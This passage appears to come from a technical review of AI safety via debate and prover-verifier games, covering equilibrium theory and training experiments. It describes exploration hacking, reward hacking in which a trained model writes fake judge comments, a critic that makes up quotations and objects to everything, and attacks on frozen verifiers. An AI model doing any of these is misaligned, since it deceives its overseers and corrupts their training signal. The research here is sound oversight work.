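The leader's payoff can also change abruptly. Suppose Alice leads in the original version of the checking game with costly checks. Bob's best reply is to skip while she lies less than 10% of the time and to check once she lies more. Just below 10% she earns about 1.02, and just above it she earns 0.80. On either side of this drop, a tiny change in her strategy doesn't change Bob's reply, so the gradient doesn't reflect the drop. Below 10%, following the gradient leads her to lie more until she crosses the threshold. The convergence result that Hammond and Adam-Day cite guarantees only a local equilibrium, so it doesn't show that training would find the best commitment overall.

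### Learning with an oracle

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, look for algorithms that work when the strategies are sentences. There are N = 2^*n* sentences of *n* bits, too many for any algorithm to keep a separate weight for each. Instead, the player consults an oracle, a black box that searches all the sentences and returns the best one against the opponent's past play.

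An oracle that always returns the exact best response isn't enough. Suppose Alice always responds to Bob's past tests by putting the bug in the function he has tested less often, which is her best response to them. A Bob who knows this can find the bug in every round. One of the two functions got at most half of his tests, so leaving the bug there throughout would have won her at least half the rounds. Her average regret therefore never falls below 0.5. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that, with N strategies, an efficient algorithm using this oracle can have regret on the order of √N, which is 2^500 when *n* is 1,000.

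Adding noise solves this problem. Before each search, a *smooth* oracle gives every strategy a random bonus, then returns the one with the highest total of past payoff and bonus. Bob can no longer predict which function Alice will choose when several have similar past payoffs, but the bonuses are too small to outweigh a large lead in past payoff. This method, called follow the perturbed leader, needs one call to the oracle per round, and its total regret grows like √(T ln N), as with multiplicative weights. This growth is slow enough to make average play nearly optimal in a zero-sum debate.

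Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm for games that aren't zero-sum. It limits *internal regret* as well, which is what a player could have gained by replacing one strategy with another every time they played it. If all players have low internal regret, the record of their joint play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no player gains by departing from the strategy that a shared random draw assigns them. This is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium.

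The algorithm works with replacement rules, such as "play *j* whenever you would have played *i*" or "always play *k*". In each round, it calls the smooth oracle many times to find the rule that would have helped most so far, and averages the results. It then plays a mixed strategy that the averaged rule leaves unchanged. With 3.5 million rounds, it needs more than 50 million oracle calls per round, or more than 10^14 in total.

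The running times of both algorithms include each call to the oracle as a single unit of time. This leaves out most of the difficulty, because searching 2^1000 sentences for the best reply is the problem that training has to solve. A developer could approximate the oracle by training a new model against a record of past opponents, but each call would then require a full training run. In a debate with several turns, a strategy is a plan for replying to every possible exchange, so there are far more strategies than sentences.

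The paper includes a small experiment with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and the judge. The debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. For up to five rounds, one argued for the correct answer to a question about the passage and the other for the most tempting wrong answer. After each round, the judge gave them a probability for each answer. Chen and colleagues tried adding noise to these probabilities, having the debaters sample their words at random, and doing both. On 100 questions, doing both made the judge significantly more likely to choose the correct answer than adding no randomness (p = 0.045).

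This is weak support for the theory. The test was one-sided, and the result would not have been significant after a standard correction for trying three kinds of noise. The experiment also didn't train the models. The noise affected how they argued within a single debate, while the theorem is about regret over many rounds of learning.

### Equilibrium as a claim in a safety case

In UK AISI's debate safety case, the developer has to defend separately the claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. Another main claim is that the system makes few mistakes in any such equilibrium. The theorems about protocols support only this second claim.

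To defend the claim about training, a developer would have to show that:

1. some pair of models of realistic size is in an approximate global equilibrium;
2. training has converged to a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help either model;
3. this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

A proof could establish the first point. For the second, UK AISI suggests checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look reasonable. In a zero-sum game, though, a flat reward curve is poor evidence of convergence. In the four-round cycle with the two functions, Alice wins exactly half the time from the start, even though the players never converge. A better test is to freeze each model in turn and train new opponents against it, as with the attacks on frozen verifiers.

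UK AISI acknowledges it has little evidence for the third point. Gradient descent might get stuck at a local equilibrium or take unrealistically long. A model may also have learned something from long experience that it could justify only with an enormous tree of arguments, which would make the equilibrium slow to reach.

The sketch identifies *exploration hacking* as the main risk, though it describes this as mostly a hunch. A model that hacks exploration avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a strong counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. Multiplicative weights rules this out by assumption, because the player learns what every strategy would have earned, including those it never played. A language model in reinforcement learning gets a reward only for what it writes. Bob could therefore do as well as any strategy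 he has tried and still have high regret compared with one he has avoided.

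## What training runs of these games found

Since 2021, several groups have trained models on prover-verifier games and debates. These experiments can test whether a theorem's assumptions hold for trained models, whether the final models are near an equilibrium, or whether training moves towards the equilibrium the theorem describes. It matters which one an experiment tested, because a run in which the models learn nothing gives no evidence about where the equilibrium lies.

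### Where gradient descent provably ends

Anil and colleagues analysed a very small game, which they call the binary erasure channel, in which they could prove where training ends up. The prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and sends one message to a verifier that can't see the bit. The message can be either the bit's true value or a blank. The verifier is rewarded for naming the bit correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers 1.

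In the honest protocol, the prover sends message 1 whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier answers 1 only when it receives that message. If both players learn by gradient descent at the same time, with suitable learning rates, they reach this protocol from any starting point where the prover gives every allowed message some probability (Theorem 4). If the prover leads, it instead learns by gradient descent to send only blanks (Theorem 5).

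Suppose the bit is 1 half of the time. When it is 0, the prover sends a blank, and when it is 1, the prover sends message 1 half of the time and a blank otherwise. One blank in three then comes from a 1, so the verifier answers 1 with probability 1/3 after a blank and with near certainty after message 1. The prover's average loss is about 1.19 bits. With the verifier fixed, the prover could lower its loss to 0.79 bits by sending message 1 whenever the bit is 1, so an ordinary update moves it in that direction. But the verifier also updates. As fewer blanks come from a 1, it gives 1 a lower probability after a blank, and the prover gains even more by sending message 1. By the end, a blank reveals a 0 as clearly as message 0 would, and the prover's loss is higher than at the start.

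A prover that leads takes the verifier's reaction into account. It would lose only 1 bit by always sending blanks, so it moves the other way.

Both theorems use the same game and the same losses. They differ only in whether the prover's gradient includes the effect of its own change on the verifier. Training reaches the honest protocol because the prover's gradient omits that effect. The learning speeds don't determine the outcome, since the proof of Theorem 4 lets the verifier learn much faster than the prover, which would normally make the verifier the follower. A prover that learned to anticipate the verifier's updates might therefore end up sending blanks even under Theorem 4's training schedule.

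Two features of the game make the proof possible. The prover can't forge message 1, so a perfect proof exists whenever the bit is 1. The prover also sends every message at the start of training, so the verifier learns what each one means. If the prover never sent message 1, the verifier might never learn to trust it, and the players could stay in the equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover.

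### Attacks on the frozen verifiers

Anil and colleagues also ran this game on a laptop, with small neural networks and 16 possible messages. They then froze the verifier and attacked it in the two ways described earlier, training the prover for another 500 steps. The verifier still accepted every true claim and no false one. For comparison, they trained another verifier with a cooperative prover, rewarded for helping the verifier answer correctly. This verifier also accepted every true claim, but both attacks got it to accept every false one.

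The second result is reported as a precision of 0, which can't be right for a verifier that accepts true claims. In the caption, the same figure is labelled specificity, the share of false claims that a verifier rejects, and 0 makes sense for that measure.

The results were similar when the verifier had to determine whether a plus sign in an image was blue. Its precision was 1.0 against a newly optimised prover and 0.99 against directly optimised messages, and the cooperative verifier again scored 0. The images are 10 by 10 pixels and the plus is 3 by 3, so it can be in only 64 places.

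On both tasks, the verifier came very close to the equilibrium in which it leads, but it is less clear how reliably training reaches that equilibrium. In the one-bit game, Anil and colleagues kept training until the frozen verifier had perfect scores. In the image task, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. A developer who couldn't measure soundness during training wouldn't know when to stop.

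### Language models as provers and verifiers

In 2024, Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols on the same tasks. In the first, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes were the same apart from their labels. The verifier learned to do this almost perfectly with the prover's help under their own protocol, nip, while the other protocols brought no improvement.

Hammond and Adam-Day explain this by a simple strategy, in which the verifier picks a random node in one graph and asks the prover for the matching node in the other. In the game of Anil and colleagues, the verifier scores poorly because it can't send messages and so can't use this strategy. Debate allows the strategy but gets the same poor score, because the strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

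In the second task, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug that a model had inserted, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o played the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day trained both for eight rounds by expert iteration, fine-tuning each model on records of its most successful earlier games. The best protocols, nip and its two-prover version, raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone.

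Some of this advantage came from how they trained the lone verifier. It accepted few programs at first, and training it only on the exchanges where it guessed correctly made it accept even fewer. When they replaced some of its guesses with the true answer, its accuracy rose a lot, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little.

They also ran each test case ten times and counted how many cases the verifier got wrong all ten times. This count is closer to the worst-case losses in their theorem than average accuracy is. But the verifier faced the same trained prover in all ten runs, so the count doesn't measure what a new prover could do.

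Kirchner and colleagues tested their verifiers against new provers, using grade-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family. In their main run, each round ended when the verifier scored the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. A verifier that does this is still unsound, so the run hadn't reached the equilibrium in their theorem.

The table shows whether later verifiers were harder to fool. Results are grouped by the verifier's size, measured as its pretraining compute relative to the prover's.

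| Verifier's size | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 of the prover | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 of the prover | Two of the three kinds of new sneaky prover kept fooling the verifier until round 4 |
| 1/100 of the prover | No new sneaky prover fooled the verifier after the first round within 8,000 training steps |
| Same as the prover | The verifier didn't become more robust in later rounds |

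Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier as large as the prover may be easy to fool because the prover can predict its mistakes. They add that they may simply have chosen poor training settings for the smallest and largest verifiers.

More surprisingly, the reward that worked best in their comparison breaks the theorem's conditions. It gives every solution with a below-average score the same penalty, even if the solution fits the prover's role. Another reward follows the theorem closely, with a fixed penalty for solutions that don't fit the role. With that reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier didn't consistently increase from round to round.

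Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they tuned the mix of training data for the reward that did better. Still, the theorem only describes the equilibria, and a reward with the right equilibria can work worse in training.

Kim and Lee tested their separate solver and translator on similar maths problems, using Llama-2-7b-chat for both roles and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translator's rewritten solutions were right for 56.9%. A prover they trained on the ordinary game got only 22.3% right.

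The 56.9% is evidence that the translator learned to keep the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time, but not that the verifier could tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for the verifier's ability is that a sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing false arguments in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee show only those two rounds. They also acknowledge that their ordinary prover couldn't reason privately before writing its solution, which may be another main cause of its low accuracy.

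### Prover-estimator debate that did not learn

Guan and Hou trained prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages that often ran to several thousand words. They used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. Larger models from other developers acted as the judge and supplied the true answers to the subclaims.

Neither player learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much its choice of words had changed, stayed almost flat. The larger models didn't do clearly better. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%.

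Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives are structurally mismatched with the way gradient-based training works, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. They argue that none of the theorem's assumptions held: the estimator wasn't calibrated, the subclaims didn't support the conclusion, the prover didn't move towards a best response, and the judge's answers were noisy.

A simpler explanation is that the models were small, the debates were shallow, the training was short, and nothing in it directly rewarded sensible subclaims. Training updated the prover only in every fifth iteration, so in a run of 100 iterations it had about 20 rounds of updates, each with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model with eight billion parameters took four days to complete 120 iterations.

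The experiment also changed the game's payoffs. In the protocol, the estimator receives the negative of the prover's reward, but Guan and Hou trained it to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gives a subclaim and the subclaim's truth value (1 or 0). They also rewarded the prover for debates that led to correct final answers, which the protocol doesn't do.

Training on the Brier score should have made the estimator's task easier, because the estimator learned from a label for every subclaim, whereas in the protocol the judge rules only on the last one. If a model can't learn to estimate probabilities even from labelled examples, the task is too hard for it or the labels are too noisy, and either problem would arise under any incentives.

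The paper's abstract states that the agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information, but the prover had barely moved from its starting point, so it hadn't converged. The experiment is useful evidence that the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet with small models and that training can get stuck at the first step toward the equilibrium. It provides almost no evidence about the equilibrium itself. Guan and Hou's plan for future work is consistent with this reading. They plan to start with reliable labels and better subclaims, then train the estimator on its own, and only then return to joint training.

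### Debate against a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far, which trained a much stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition-style maths problems. A single model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so the training used no true answers.

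For comparison, they trained the same model with the same judge but without Bob, which is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Alice soon learned to fool the judge, for example by writing comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of her solutions. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob in the game, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed near its starting level for much longer than without him. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady, compared with a peak of 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop the baseline run at its peak.

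Kenton and colleagues also looked for signs of convergence. They had each version of Alice play the versions of Bob from 5% of the run earlier and later. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob kept improving against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After that there was no consistent improvement and no clear sign of cycling. This is better evidence of convergence than a flat reward curve, but it only compares versions from nearby points in training. If no Alice in the run discovered a certain trick, none of these matches would reveal that Bob can't counter it.

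The experiment also contradicted the assumption that the judge is reliable. In early runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. He wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. When Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her reward hardly depends on whether she is right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training.

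Even with the limit, Bob didn't become honest in the sense of the theorems. One of his prompts told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, and had learned to complain about ambiguities in the wording of the problem. He occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes this way, while conceding won him none. Bob loses nothing by accepting an honest answer in the checking game, but he gains by objecting to everything when the judge can be swayed, so honesty is not a best response there.

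This got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting the verdict to 50 words. Bob began to make up quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique kept the verdicts more accurate and brought her own accuracy almost back to what it was with the normal judge. In early tests with the normal judge, the extra turn showed no benefit.

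Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time with a smaller open model and easier maths problems. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, Alice's accuracy rose there too, but Bob increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model had little left to learn on those problems, which they think is why its trainers limited how long it could reason. Debate training with a weak judge raised accuracy in both experiments, but they differed in whether the judge stayed reliable.

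### Training the critic separately

In these debates, Bob has to recognise an error and convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues separated the two tasks by freezing Alice's solutions and training Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to classify the solutions as right or wrong accurately when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were noisy. So Bob can know that an answer is wrong and still be unable to win, even though the proofs assume that a judge accepts a correct objection.

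*Critique-RL* (2025) reports a related difficulty in a cooperative setting, where a critic comments on a model's answer and the model then revises it. Rewarding the critic only when the revised answer was correct didn't produce effective critics, because it put the critic's ability to judge answers in conflict with its ability to give useful feedback. The remedy was to train the critic in two stages.

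*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code and logic puzzles without training the debaters. Debate improved the judge's verdicts only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and further rebuttals made no difference. The experiment tests an assumption behind every protocol in which Bob has to find the error himself. The result also means adding an untrained critic isn't enough when critic and judge have similar ability. Kenton and colleagues similarly found in early runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic.

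*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, gives the critic a different task. The critic names one specific requirement that the answer probably violates, and an external validator checks only that requirement. Both the critic and the model that wrote the answer are then trained on the result. This design is close to doubly-efficient debate and leaves the critic less room to win by persuasion, but it still needs a validator that can determine whether each requirement is met.

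*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) trains a model to handle false objections as well as true ones. If the model's solution is wrong, a helpful critic points out the error. If the solution is right, a misleading critic invents an error and wins if the model abandons its correct answer. Choosing between the critics requires knowing the right answers, but the game gives the model regular practice against the kind of spurious objection that Bob learned to make in Kenton and colleagues' debates.

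### What a newly trained opponent can gain

None of these experiments has shown that a pair of debating language models is near an equilibrium. The most direct test is to freeze each player in turn, train a new opponent against it, and measure how much more reward the new opponent gets than the old one did.

Let *a* and *b* be the trained Alice and Bob, and let *a′* and *b′* be new ones, each trained against the frozen opponent. In a zero-sum game with payoff u to Alice,

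Alice's gain = u(a′, b) − u(a, b)

Bob's gain = u(a, b) − u(a, b′).

Suppose the trained Alice wins 50% of her debates. A new Alice wins 70% against the frozen Bob, and a new Bob holds the frozen Alice to 45%. The gains are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the pair is at least 20 points away from equilibrium.

In a game with a leader, this is enough to test the follower, but testing the leader requires training a new follower against each alternative leader and then comparing the results. Kirchner and colleagues' training rounds come close to this test for the verifier, which is the leader. Later verifiers held out longer against new provers, so the first ones weren't the best available leaders.

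As with attacks on a frozen verifier, a small gain may mean only that the new opponent trained too briefly or started in the wrong place. It is therefore better to report how the gain grows with training, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they counted the steps needed to fool each verifier. The new opponent should get at least as much training as the old one and be trained from several starting points, including some where it already uses a known trick, such as Bob's long critiques. Each starting point requires another training run, so the test takes a lot of compute for a large model.

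A gain also doesn't show how the new player achieved it. A new Alice might win more debates because she has found a way to fool the judge or because she solves more problems correctly. Either would mean that the old pair wasn't in equilibrium, but only the first would mean that the game rewards dishonesty. On tasks with known answers, the developer can distinguish the two explanations by measuring her accuracy along with her reward.

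Kenton and colleagues could run a version of this test without training anything new. The model that they trained on true answers reached 77.3%, so a more accurate Alice of the same size exists, and they could let her play against the Bob from the debate run. If she won more often than the Alice he trained with, then the debate run had stopped short of an equilibrium, because a better strategy was available that training hadn't found. If she won less often, she might never have learned to write for this judge, or the judge and Bob together might not reward the extra accuracy. To tell which, they would have to keep training her against the frozen Bob and check whether she stayed as accurate.
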